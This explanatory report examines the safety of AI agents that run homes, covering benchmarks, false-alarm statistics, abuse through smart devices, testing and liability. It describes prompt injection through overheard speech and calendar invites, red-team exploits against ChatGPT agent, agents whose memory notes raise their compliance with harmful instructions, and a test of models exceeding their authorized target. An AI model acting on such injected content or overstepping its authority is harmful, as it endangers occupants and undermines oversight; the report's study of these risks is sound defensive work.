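A home agent can act on words that weren't meant for it, such as a film character saying "turn off the lights" or a grandmother telling her daughter on the phone to leave the door open for the plumber. In 2017, a Burger King television commercial deliberately activated Google's speakers and had them read out a description of a hamburger. Those speakers listened for a wake phrase, but an agent that listens and watches continuously can misinterpret far more, including a note on the fridge.

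*PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell a real command from such background material. Two researchers acted out scenes in a home with a speaker, lights, cameras and a television. The benchmark has 19 scenarios. Seventeen are video clips, and two are still images that test whether a model can tell an empty room from an occupied one. Some scenarios come in pairs that differ only in the detail that matters, such as a real fall and a yoga pose, or a command and someone talking to themselves.

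For each clip, the agent considered one action, such as switching off a light or sending an emergency alert, and had to carry it out, block it or ask the user. Carrying out the action was right in only three of the 17 clips: the real fall and two clearly addressed commands.

The researchers compared conventional detectors, which react to a wake word, a body position or words on a screen, with language models that can process video and sound. The detectors would have acted in all 17 clips, so they got the three real cases right and the other 14 wrong. The language models' mistakes were mostly failures to act when they should have. The main video model acted wrongly in at most one of the 14 clips, but failed to act in all three real cases. Giving it a transcript of the speech raised the number of wrong actions to four, because the transcripts were poor. None of the nine setups with language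 models sent the alert for the real fall.

Overall accuracy doesn't show this. The most accurate setup never acted, which was the right decision in 14 of 17 clips (82%). Another model asked the user in nearly every clip, but this may not have been caution, because it changed its decision in 16 of the 17 clips when the researchers repeated the test.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that homes should combine the two approaches. Choosing the better of the detectors and the main video model for each clip would give 16 right answers out of 17, but this is an upper limit calculated afterwards, and nobody has built software to make the choice. They also suggest using a motion sensor to detect a possible fall and a language model to filter out false alarms. Their own results count against this, because the same models would have dismissed the real fall. It would be safer to have the model ask whether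 the person is all right, and to raise the alarm if nobody answers.

The study is a pilot with only three real cases, so one clip changes the success rate by 33 percentage points. The models were fairly small open ones, and the researchers wrote down what a conventional detector would do instead of running one. The result can't be used to predict how Alexa Plus or Gemini would behave. It does show that a home agent needs two scores, one for acting when it shouldn't and one for failing to act when it should.

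### When the people at home disagree

Only one of the 19 scenarios involved occupants who wanted different things. Its accepted answers were to block the action or ask the user, but an agent that asks still has to decide which user to ask.

Products mainly control who can use a device. Google Home distinguishes administrators, who can add and remove people, from members with fewer rights. Apple's Home app lets the owner decide whether a resident can control the home remotely, and it can restrict a guest to certain locks at certain hours. Alexa can require a spoken PIN before it unlocks a door. This helps prevent speech from a television from unlocking the door, but is less effective against a child who has heard the number. Voice recognition can help tell people apart, but it may fail if someone has a cold or plays a recording.

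None of these rules covers disagreements between two people with equal rights. With a thermostat on the wall, the last person to touch it sets the temperature, and the other can change it back. But if one parent tells an agent to keep the house at 18 degrees and the other turns the heating up to 21, the agent may treat the change as an error and reverse it every time. The first parent's preference would then prevail, and the other would have to argue with the agent to change the temperature.

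A better rule for comfort would give the people in the room priority over someone who is out, and have the agent report a conflict to both adults instead of resolving it quietly. Safety needs different rules. Anyone inside, including a child or a guest, should be able to get out and call for help, and no instruction from the account holder should override that. A six-year-old shouldn't be able to unlock the front door for a visitor, but the agent should act at once if the same child says Grandma has fallen.

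A babysitter needs to control the lights and heating and use a door code until midnight, but she doesn't need to switch off the cameras or read the calendar. Her access should expire automatically, because few parents will remember to remove it.

### Partners and former partners

Defenses against prompt injection don't help when the harmful instruction comes from the account holder. In 2018, the New York Times reported on abusers who used smart devices to frighten and control women. One woman's air conditioner kept switching off without her touching it, and the code on another's front door changed every day. A study the same year by Diana Freed and colleagues found that abusive partners often need no technical skill, because they use the ordinary controls on accounts and devices they can already access.

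An agent makes it easier for one person to control another through the devices in their home. Instead of opening an app each time he wants to lower the heating, a husband can give one standing instruction, such as "keep it at 14 when she's home alone," and the agent will carry it out for months.

Some agents would refuse that request as worded. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, on 112 harmful computer tasks, including surveillance and collecting data without permission. Without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, Mythos 5.1 refused 86% of the tasks and Opus 5 refused 94%.

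Whether an agent refuses a harmful request may also depend on when in a session the request comes. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, tested seven open models with harmful requests from users, either at the start of a session or after some ordinary tasks. All seven were least safe at the start. The best model behaved safely 83% of the time on the first request and 92% after 20 ordinary tasks, while the worst went from 6% to 58%. This could matter for a home speaker if each command starts a new session. Most of these models were small, though, and products on sale may behave differently.

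The larger problem is that most controlling orders look harmless. "Lock the front door at ten" and "tell me when someone comes home" are sensible requests in one family and a way to control someone in another, and the agent usually can't tell the difference. Training the agent to refuse therefore can't be the main protection. Products should limit what any one person can do to the others. Every adult should be able to see who has access, which standing instructions are active and who gave them. They should also be able to override the heating and lights by hand, and to leave the home's shared account without the account holder's approval.

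A former partner is a harder case because they once had legitimate access. Suppose Tom moves out of Nadia's home in September, and in November the heating still goes off at night. Tom may still be an administrator, know the door code, or have his own agent connected to the house. If Nadia is also an administrator, she can remove him, change the codes and passwords, and disconnect any agent she doesn't recognize. If Tom set up the account, she may have to reset each device and set it up again, unless the company can transfer the account to the person who lives there.

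Even then, Tom knows her email address, and the calendar attack required nothing else. She can set Google Calendar to add invitations only from known senders, but Tom, as her former husband, is probably one of them, so she would have to block him separately.

Removing someone can also alert them, which may put the other person in danger if the relationship is abusive. Domestic abuse organizations therefore generally advise making a safety plan first, from a device the abuser can't see. In England and Wales, controlling or coercive behavior toward a partner has been a crime since 2015, and since 2023 the law has also covered former partners who live elsewhere. The agent's log could be valuable evidence for Nadia if it names the person behind each command and Tom can't delete it.

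## What can go wrong when an agent runs the home, and how is it tested first?

An agent can endanger a home even if nobody manipulates it and the family agrees on what it should do. It might misunderstand a request, overlook a fire or lose its connection at a bad moment. A mistake with a door, a heater or a smoke alarm can injure someone, not just cost money as a wrong hotel booking does.

### Which mistakes people can undo

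An agent can do something it shouldn't, such as unlocking the back door, turning off the heating or silencing a smoke alarm. It can also miss a danger, raise a false alarm, or stop working when the internet, the power or the provider's servers fail.

These mistakes may cause permanent harm before anyone notices them, even though someone can switch almost any device back in a second.

| Failure | Easy to fix | Permanent |
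|---|---|---|
| Unlocks the back door at night | The lock | A burglary, or a toddler who has wandered out |
| Turns off the heating in January | The room temperature, within hours | A burst pipe, or hypothermia in a frail grandmother |
| Silences a smoke alarm | The alarm, if no fire starts | The minutes lost if one does |
| Misses a fall | Nothing | The hours spent on the floor |
| Calls an ambulance for a yoga pose | The call, if someone cancels it in time | The crew's time |
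| Goes offline | Most functions, once the connection returns | Whatever happened in the meantime |

The family usually has hours to notice that the heating is off, but may have only seconds to notice that a door has been unlocked. An agent can therefore reasonably adjust the heating on its own, as long as the thermostat itself blocks settings below, say, 16 degrees. The agent should ask for new confirmation each time it unlocks a door. There is hardly any reason to let an agent silence a smoke alarm, because when cooking sets one off, the person cooking is usually close enough to silence it by hand.

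Software simpler than an AI agent has already caused safety problems in the home. In April 2014, Nest stopped selling its Protect smoke alarm, which people could silence by waving, after finding that they might do so by accident during a real fire.

### Two false alarms a day

Suppose an agent checks short video clips from a home's cameras for emergencies. It gets 200 clips a day, or 73,000 a year, and one of them shows a real emergency. It recognizes 95% of real emergencies and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless clips. These rates are invented, but they would look excellent on a product page. In an average year, the family would get:

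- false alarms: 72,999 × 0.01 ≈ 730
- true alerts: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- chance that a given alert is real: 0.95 / (730 + 0.95) ≈ 0.13%, or about one in 770

The agent is right about 99% of harmless clips and still disturbs the family twice a day. As with filters for prompt injection, most alerts are false because real cases are rare. Better detection hardly helps. If the agent caught every emergency, one alert in 731 would be real. The false alarm rate matters far more:

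| False alarms per harmless clip | False alarms a year | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 730 | 1 in 770 |
| 0.1% | 73 | 1 in 78 |
| 0.01% | 7 | 1 in 9 |
| 0.001% | 0.7 | more than half |

If the agent called an ambulance on every alert, a million such homes would generate 730 million false calls a year. 911 centers in the United States receive about 240 million calls a year, according to their national association.

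Simpler devices already raise false alarms. A US Justice Department guide for police estimated that 94% to 98% of burglar alarm calls were false. In early 2023, emergency centers near Colorado ski resorts were getting dozens of automatic crash reports a week from the phones and watches of skiers who had only fallen.

### When the agent should call for help

An agent can reduce false calls by checking with a second sensor and then with the person. Suppose a wristband also detects 95% of emergencies and gives a false signal for 1% of harmless clips, and that its errors are unrelated to the camera's. If the agent acts only when both signal an emergency, the 730 false alarms fall to about seven. If it then asks aloud whether everyone is all right, and people answer nine times out of ten when nothing is wrong, it makes fewer than one false call a year.

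But the agent now misses about 10% of emergencies instead of 5%, since both sensors have to detect them. The sensors' errors are also probably related in practice, because someone dropping heavily onto the sofa may cause a false alarm from both the camera and the wristband.

Apple's watches use a similar procedure after a hard fall. The watch asks whether the wearer is all right. If the wearer then stays still for about a minute, it counts down for 30 seconds with a loud alert before calling emergency services. A short delay is acceptable after most falls, but not in a fire, so a smoke detector should sound immediately and let people cancel afterwards.

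For a camera alert, the agent should probably ask the occupant first and then contact a relative or a monitoring center, where a human can look at the clip. It should call emergency services by itself only if nobody answers and a second sensor also detects an emergency. If an occupant says "call an ambulance," the agent should call at once, because people rarely say that by mistake.

Engineers can also suppress false alarms too much. In the PromptShield Home pilot, the language models rarely acted when they shouldn't have, but none sent the alert for the real fall.

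### Valid and invalid commands

Most tests of home agents measure the more basic ability to operate the devices. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has 100 virtual homes with at least 47 devices each, and more than 170,000 commands written with the help of GPT-3.5. Some commands are impossible because they mention a device or function that the home doesn't have. The model gets a list of the rooms, the devices and their current settings, and has to produce the right instruction for each device or report an error.

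The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on 74% of all commands after seeing four worked examples. It got 84% of valid single-device commands right and correctly rejected 88% of impossible ones. But it succeeded on just 38% of commands that mixed possible and impossible instructions, such as "turn off the oven, lock the garage and dim the nursery lamp" in a home without a nursery lamp.

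Li and colleagues found that models given an impossible command sometimes operated a different device. They warn that this could turn on a kitchen appliance or unlock a door. This is worse than doing nothing, because the person who gave the command has no reason to check the device that changed.

The 38% understates how many operations the model got right, because one mistake fails the whole command. HomeBench also reports an F1 score, which gives partial credit by combining the share of the model's operations that were correct with the share of the required operations that it carried out. On mixed commands, o3-mini had an F1 of 86%. These commands contain about six operations on average, and a model that gets each one right 86% of the time would get all six right about 40% of the time (0.86^6).

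In October 2026, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez reported an F1 of 89.9% on 250 of the mixed commands, using a Grok model with automatically improved instructions. By the same rough calculation, the model would get about half of these commands completely right. Its gain over o3-mini is smaller than the margin of error, which the researchers put at up to 6.2 percentage points for a sample of that size.

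An agent that passes HomeBench can translate clear orders into device commands and recognize when an order can't be carried out in that home. The test doesn't check whether an order is wise, so "Turn on the stove" counts as valid in any home with a stove, even if everyone has just left for the airport.

### Vague requests, memory and schedules

People often speak to a home less clearly than that. *SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, includes complaints like "the dining room feels like a steamer" and requests to set an air conditioner "the same way as before." Its 1,100 tasks take place in simulated homes, the largest with 135 devices. After the agent acts, software checks whether the home is in the correct state. This is a useful safety check because the agent fails if it has changed any device that the request didn't concern.

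The researchers tested 13 models in two ways. In one, the model got a written summary of the home. In the other, it had to look up the devices and their settings itself, as an agent in a real home would. The table shows three of the models in the second version:

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple control | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| Several devices or conditions | 84% | 81% | 78% |
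| Vague requests | 92% | 91% | 85% |
| Automatic rules | 64% | 69% | 49% |
| Follow-up requests | 89% | 85% | 87% |
| Remembered preferences | 86% | 80% | 74% |
| Questions about the home | 88% | 92% | 91% |
| Average | 85% | 84% | 80% |

Looking around the home helped most with vague requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled only 61% of them correctly from the summary alone. An agent that can check whether the dining room has an air conditioner, and whether it is already on, can better decide whether to act or ask.

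Automatic rules, such as turning on the stair lights whenever a sensor detects motion, were the main weakness. No model got more than 71% of them right in either version. A mistake in such a rule is more serious than a mistake in a single command because it repeats, often when nobody is watching. Some of the failures may be minor, though, because a rule counts as correct only if it triggers under exactly the same conditions as the reference answer.

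The models also did worse in larger homes, which have more devices that are easy to mix up. Newer models may do better on all of this.

SimuHome, by Gyuhyeon Seo and colleagues, adds the passage of time by running its 600 tasks in a simulator where temperature and humidity change after the agent acts. This matters because a heater may accept a command immediately but take half an hour to warm a bedroom. In the first version of the paper, from September 2025, the best model, GPT-4.1, completed 54% of the tasks, and scheduling was again a particular weakness. An agent that passes can plan around such delays, at least when the simulated heater behaves like the real one.

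### Recognizing danger

SmartHome-Bench, which Xinyi Zhao and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether models can spot unusual events in 1,203 clips from home cameras. The clips fall into seven categories, including baby monitoring, care of older people and wildlife. Models at the time did poorly. The researchers improved accuracy by about 12% when they gave a model rules for each category and had it review its first answer.

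An agent often needs more than video to tell whether something is wrong. If the oven is on at six in the evening, someone is probably cooking dinner, but at three in the morning, someone may have forgotten to turn it off. SmartBench, from Qingsong Zou and colleagues (2026), therefore gives models unusual device states together with what people in the home have been doing.

Scores on such tests can badly mislead a buyer, because the tests contain far more emergencies than a home does. Researchers would otherwise have to collect 73,000 clips to include one emergency. Suppose half the clips in a test show an emergency, and the agent has the same 95% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate as before. About 99% of its alerts in the test would be real, compared with 0.13% in the family's home. A buyer needs to know how many false alarms the product raises per week in ordinary homes, and none of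 these benchmarks measures that.

### When the connection fails

On October 20, 2025, a fault at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services disrupted Alexa speakers and Ring cameras for hours. Muse, Instinct and ChatGPT's dots also run in the cloud, so a similar fault could stop a household from controlling its home through them.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested how well models respond to failures in the home, including power cuts, cloud outages, sensors that disagree and threats to life. No model had an F1 above 49%. These scores are poor, but the test had only 25 cases and a margin of error of about ten percentage points. It also compared each response with a single reference answer, although there may be several sensible ways to respond to a power cut.

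Even a perfect score wouldn't help if the agent was unreachable. The researchers point out that running a model on a home computer removes the dependence on the internet. Most households won't do this, and the computer would still stop in a power cut unless it had a battery.

A more practical protection is to decide in advance what each device does when it receives no instructions. The thermostat should keep to its last schedule, and the front door should stay locked from the outside but open by hand from the inside. A smoke alarm should run on its own battery and sound without needing a command. The family can check all of this in ten minutes by unplugging the router.

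### What a clean record proves

A test with no failures sounds like proof of safety, but how much it proves depends on the number of trials. If an agent fails with probability p, and each trial is independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 60 trials without a failure, the bound is about 5%. After 300, it is about 1%, which is no lower than the rate that gave the family two false alarms a day.

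OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. That is a big improvement whatever the sample size, but the announcement doesn't give the number of trials. The true rate could be as high as 3% if there were 100 trials, or 0.3% if there were 1,000. The test was also based on a hacking incident, so it is only indirect evidence about how an agent would handle locks and heaters.

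False alarms are fairly easy to measure this way. To show with 95% confidence that an agent raises no more than about one false alarm a year per home, a company would need to run it on about 219,000 harmless clips without a false alarm. A hundred homes produce that many clips in 11 days.

Missed emergencies are much harder to measure. To show that an agent misses no more than 1% of them, the company would need to record 300 emergencies in a row without a miss. If each home has one emergency a year, that means monitoring 300 homes for a year. Researchers therefore stage falls, but an actor who drops onto a mat may look different from an older woman who slides down beside her bed.

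Trials in the same home aren't independent. If the agent mistakes the family's dog for an intruder, it may do so in every clip with the dog. And 300 clips from a home without pets would never reveal the problem. Thirty clips from each of ten homes are therefore better evidence than 300 from one.

### Simulated homes and missing people

Nearly all the benchmarks use simulated homes, because testing a faulty agent on a real gas stove would be dangerous and a simulator can run thousands of tasks overnight. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez also tried their agent in a live installation with a mixture of real and dummy devices. They sensibly left out anything critical, so their trial provides no direct evidence about how the agent would handle a real door lock.

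A simulator also leaves out much of what goes wrong in a house, such as a sticking lock, a sensor with a flat battery or a curtain in front of the camera. In HomeBench, an agent passes when it writes the correct command, but in a real home the device may still fail to carry it out.

Tests usually leave out the occupants too. Li, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *From Ideal to Real*, tried to include them by having language models play the part. Each model received the time, the temperature, the humidity and the state of seven devices, and decided what to switch on. Software then checked whether its choices broke any of ten rules, such as never running the heater and the air conditioner together. This can reveal conflicts that a designer who assumes sensible behavior would miss.

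But the simulated occupants were small, old models that had to give reasons for each choice in a fixed format, which real occupants rarely do. One of the answers the researchers chose as an ideal example gives the room temperature as 0°C in one line and 16°C in another. The setup also involved only one decision-maker at a time, while a real home may have two parents who disagree, a child pressing buttons and a visitor who doesn't know the agent exists.

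### Changes after the test

Even a thorough test applies only to the version the company tested. In January 2016, a faulty software update drained the batteries of some Nest thermostats and left homes without heating. In August 2017, the lock maker LockState sent the wrong update to several hundred smart locks, some of them on Airbnb rentals, and their keypads stopped working.

With AI agents, the change can be harder to notice because everything still works. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that dots ran on GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI introduced them in September. OpenAI now spreads tasks over several models, so a household that tested its dot in September may now have a different agent.

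An agent's behavior can change even if its model stays the same, because the agent keeps notes on earlier tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models collect notes from harmless household tasks in a simulator. When then given harmful household instructions, all seven agents carried out more of them than before they collected the notes. The rate rose from 30% to 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 21% to 29% for GPT-4o.

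The researchers checked whether longer prompts alone could explain this. In a second version of the experiment, where the agent updated its notes as it worked, Claude carried out 37% of the harmful instructions. The rate was 27% when the researchers replaced the notes with general instructions of the same length, so the content of the notes was probably the cause. Notes from successful tasks describe how to get things done, such as how to light a burner, and contain little about when to stop. Adding notes about refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse some harmless requests.

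Sun's team found almost the opposite. Their agents became safer after some ordinary tasks, but they had just done those tasks in the same session, while Zhao's agents retrieved selected notes from a separate memory. A provider therefore can't assume that experience makes an agent safer or less safe, and has to test the agent with the kind of memory it will have in use.

This also applies to dots. OpenAI's Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes them as learning continuously from feedback and connecting to more than 4,000 apps. Those apps can form about eight million pairs, so nobody can test every combination before release. But the provider can repeat a fixed set of safety checks whenever the model or memory system changes. A family can do something similar at home. Once a month, they could ask the agent to turn on a device that doesn't exist and see whether anything else switches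 on.

### What providers do before release

Providers normally start with adversarial testing, in which people try to make the agent misbehave. Before the 2025 release of ChatGPT agent, 16 security researchers with doctorates had 40 hours to attack it and found seven exploits that worked broadly, VentureBeat reports. A wider network of testers submitted 110 attacks, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. These numbers can't be turned into a failure rate for normal use, because the testers were looking for weak points. The testing was mainly useful because it let OpenAI fix flaws before customers encountered them.

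The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested that agent. CAISI had early access and later attacked the released version, according to OpenAI. The center found two new vulnerabilities that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is the closest thing to an official test of a consumer agent, but it was a voluntary security exercise and didn't involve a home.

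Staff trials come next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes testing a model's alignment and closely monitoring its behavior while employees use it, before the public can. Meta's staff provided this kind of useful feedback when they reported Muse's unrequested booking. But AI company employees differ from someone like a visiting grandmother because they know what an agent is and often enjoy trying to break it.

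OpenAI also published a safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on September 3, almost four weeks before dots came out. It covers prompt injection, obeying restrictions and deception, and includes outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research. None of its headings on robustness or alignment mentions home devices. The recent reports listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page cover models and an image generator, among other things, but none is specifically about dots. A report on the model is useful, but many home hazards depend on what the provider has built around the model, such as tools, memory and approval steps.

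OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts. Such a check can catch mistakes that testing missed, but it needs testing too.

The last stage of testing is a limited launch. OpenAI released dots in stages, and *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (Dent, 2026) reports that it was still testing them on the $20 plan on November 20. Less than a day before introducing dots, OpenAI also delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*.

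A limited launch can reveal faults that laboratory tests would miss. If a fault affects one home in 10,000 each month, a launch in 100,000 homes should produce about ten cases in the first month. But the company learns about them only if people notice and report them, and early customers aren't typical. Someone who pays $100 a month for an agent probably watches it more closely than someone who gets it with a cheaper subscription.

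Google's early-access program for Gemini on home speakers and cameras was a similar kind of launch. Ryan Whitwam, who tested Gemini for Ars Technica, received a summary describing a deer briefly entering his family room, which had not happened. The mistake did little harm because the software only wrote a summary, but it could have been more serious if the software had been able to call animal control. This is a good reason to have a home agent only describe what it sees for some months before allowing it to act. Still, an early-access program makes customers and their guests part of the test.

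Outside assessment is increasing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will independently evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. They will have better access than most outsiders, but they will study the company's models in general, not how an agent behaves in a home.

### Standards for alarms and connected devices

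A $20 smoke alarm has to pass stricter official tests of whether it responds correctly than an AI agent does. Alarm standards specify what the device must detect and how quickly, while standards for connected devices mostly concern security.

| Standard | Products | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| UL 217 (US) | Smoke alarms | Sound in time for smoldering and flaming fires, but not too early when hamburgers are cooking |
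| UL 2034 (US) | Carbon monoxide alarms | Sound within 4 to 15 minutes at 400 parts per million, but stay silent for 30 days at 30 parts per million |
| ETSI EN 303 645 (Europe) | Connected consumer devices | No shared default passwords, a way to report flaws, security updates, and resilience to network and power failures |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Connected products and software, with most duties from December 2027 | Secure design, handling of vulnerabilities and security updates |

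Smoke alarm standards cover both missed fires and false alarms, because people soon disable an alarm that sounds whenever someone cooks. The hamburger test checks whether an alarm sounds for ordinary cooking smoke, just as a yoga pose tests whether a fall-detection camera reports a fall when someone is only exercising.

The security standards also matter, because a stranger who takes over a lock can do more harm than a confused agent. But a certified lock will still open when an agent sends the command by mistake, because the lock can check whether the command comes from an authorized account but not whether opening the door is a good idea.

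The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to covering the agent. It lists general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes as "important" products, along with smart locks, security cameras and alarm systems. Makers of these products must follow a recognized European standard or have an outside body assess the product. The assessment concerns cybersecurity, so an assistant could pass it and still turn off the heating in January because it misunderstood a request.

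No official test appears to cover whether a home agent makes the right decisions. Such a test could follow the alarm standards by combining staged emergencies with ordinary scenes that resemble them, then add impossible commands and a disconnected router. Its results would have to list missed dangers and false alarms separately. Certifying an agent is harder than certifying a smoke alarm, whose design stays the same after testing, because the agent may change within a month. Its certificate would therefore have to expire whenever the provider changes the model, unless the new version passes the same tests.

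Until such a test exists, certified detectors should work independently of the agent. The agent can still help when one goes off, for instance by turning on the stair lights and phoning a neighbor, but it shouldn't be able to silence the detector.

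## Who pays when the agent makes a mistake?

Testing can't prevent every mistake, so somebody has to pay for the ones it misses. Suppose Daniel, who lives in Boston, has to be in Chicago on May 14 for his sister's wedding. He tells his agent the date and lets it buy a ticket for up to $500 without asking him again. The agent buys a nonrefundable $480 ticket for May 4.

Daniel can try to get his money back from the airline, his card issuer or the agent's provider. Each claim depends on a different fact, so he could lose all three even if everyone agrees that the agent made a mistake.

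### The first 24 hours

Daniel's best chance is the US 24-hour cancellation rule. If he notices the wrong date soon enough, he can usually get a full refund regardless of who was at fault.

The 24 hours start at booking. If the agent buys the ticket on Friday night and Daniel reads the confirmation on Sunday, he is too late. The booking must also be made at least seven days before the flight on the ticket departs, not the flight he wanted. If the agent makes its mistake on April 29, the wedding is 15 days away but the ticketed flight leaves in five, so the rule doesn't apply.

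The rule applies to airlines but not to online travel agencies, although many agencies offer something similar. An airline can instead offer a free 24-hour hold, in which case it doesn't have to refund people who paid immediately, and an agent told to buy may well skip the hold. In the EU and the UK, the 14-day right to cancel online purchases doesn't cover flights.

A nonrefundable ticket may still be worth something after that, because many US airlines let customers move an ordinary economy ticket to another date if they pay the fare difference. If the May 14 flight costs $530, the mistake costs Daniel $50. The cheapest tickets, usually called basic economy, often don't allow this, and an agent looking for the lowest price is likely to pick one.

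### Does the ticket bind him?

Daniel might argue that he never agreed to fly on May 4. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act makes this hard to argue because it recognizes contracts made by software. The drafters' official comment describes such software as a tool and the person who uses it as generally responsible for the results. They were thinking of programs that reorder stock when it runs low, but they foresaw software that acts autonomously and left room for courts to adapt. A similar rule in a federal law from 2000 also covers New York.

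A court might instead apply agency law and consider what authority the airline reasonably believed the agent had. Either way, the outcome probably depends on what the airline knew. It received an ordinary order for May 4 with a valid card, and no signed mandate showing the right date. The general law of mistake supports the same result, since people can rarely escape a contract over their own side's error unless the other side caused it or should have noticed it.

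In the Massachusetts version of the act, the Legislature's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record* lets someone who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent undo the transaction if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. A typical case is a customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website with no confirmation page.

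In *From Chatbot to Checkout*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reads this rule more broadly, as letting people get out of purchases by transactional agents that gave them no chance to correct an error. The wording doesn't support that reading well when the agent is the buyer's own, because the rule covers an error "made by the individual," and the official comment excludes errors by software. Daniel's agent made the error, since he had given it the right date.

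Daniel could reply that the law treats his agent's acts as his, so its error is his too. But even if a court agreed, the airline's website almost certainly displayed the date before payment, and the agent clicked past it. According to the official comment, a confirmation screen is enough to satisfy the rule. The rule would help Daniel more if he had mistyped the date while using an airline's own booking agent and it had bought the ticket immediately. The airline couldn't remove that protection in its terms.

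### What the card issuer covers

Daniel may next call his card issuer and report the charge as unauthorized. It is unauthorized in the everyday sense, because he never approved a flight on May 4. Under US payments law, though, whether a charge is unauthorized depends mainly on who had permission to use the card, not on whether they bought the right thing.

| | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
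| A payment is unauthorized if | The person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit | The person who made it had no actual authority, the customer got no benefit, and the customer hadn't given that person the card or code |
| Most the customer can lose on an unauthorized payment | $50 | $50 after a prompt report of a lost or stolen card, up to $500 after a slower one, and possibly more after 60 days |
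| Federal right to dispute goods or services that didn't arrive as agreed | Yes | No, though the card network's rules may help |
| During a dispute | The customer can withhold the disputed amount | The money has already left the account, though the bank may have to return it provisionally |

The credit card test is broad. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the US law firm Goodwin, argues that the test may cover an agent that exceeds what its user allowed. Daniel gave the agent his card and told it to buy a plane ticket, so he would struggle to show that the agent had no authority at all.

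Apparent authority isn't enough to make a debit card payment authorized, but Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, removes much of the extra protection this seems to give customers. Under the text in the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations, a payment doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the payer the means of access, unless the customer has told the bank that the payer no longer has permission. *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, counts debit cards, PINs and other ways for a consumer to start a transfer as means of access, which is probably broad enough to include a payment token.

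Both tests refer to a "person," which software isn't, but this doesn't help Daniel much. Either the provider used his card with his permission or he used it himself through a tool, and he authorized the payment in both cases.

The outcome therefore depends on whether Daniel had given the agent access and not withdrawn it. If he had told his bank a week earlier that the agent could no longer pay from his account, he could report the debit payment as unauthorized. Disconnecting the agent in its own app may not be enough, because the bank may never hear about it.

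With a credit card, Daniel can also dispute a purchase that he didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, within 60 days of the first statement that includes the charge. But the airline agreed to fly him on May 4 and is ready to do so. The dispute would be much stronger if the provider, rather than the airline, had sold him the ticket, since he had asked the provider for May 14. He can check the name on his card statement to see which of them charged him.

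Goodwin expects some customers who simply regret a purchase to claim a failed delivery. If the card issuer accepts such a dispute, the seller usually bears the loss, and a seller with too many disputes may pay penalties or lose its card service. Large sellers can negotiate contracts that pass the loss to the agent's provider, but a small hotel probably can't, so small sellers have good reason to be wary of agents.

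Revell (2026) reports in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* that a group of global banks thinks shopping agents may outpace consumer protections. Visa now requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce its limits and keep records. Goodwin points out that a provider that follows the network's rules will probably avoid network fines, but customers can still sue.

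### The claim against the provider

If the airline keeps the money and the card issuer rejects the dispute, Daniel's remaining claim is against the company whose agent got the date wrong. The law on such claims is the least settled. Goodwin considers the rules between users and their banks fairly clear, but finds no statute governing disputes between users and providers when an agent exceeds its authority. Courts would have to apply general principles case by case.

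Daniel could argue that the provider broke its contract by not doing what he asked, or that the provider was legally his agent. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, consider the second argument possible when a company operates the software for its customer. The provider would then owe him duties of care, obedience and loyalty. A court would look at factors such as how he set up the AI agent and what terms he accepted.

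A traveler may also have a claim under consumer protection law if the provider misled him. *AI Concierge Services*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives the example of a traveler who asks for a hotel in Naples and gets a nonrefundable room in Naples, Florida, although the flight goes to Rome. If the provider's software confirmed that the room met the traveler's requirements, he could argue that the confirmation was misleading. The US Federal Trade Commission has said that AI companies are not exempt from existing law.

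Daniel's claim would probably depend on the record of what he asked for. If he wrote "May 14," the agent got it wrong, but if he wrote "May 4" by mistake, it did what he asked. If he wrote "the Friday of the wedding" and his calendar had two different dates for the wedding, a court would have to decide whether the agent should have asked.

Goodwin describes a harder case where an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveler never mentioned connection times but presumably wanted enough time to catch the flight. A provider can't list every such condition in advance, so adding more settings won't prevent all these disputes.

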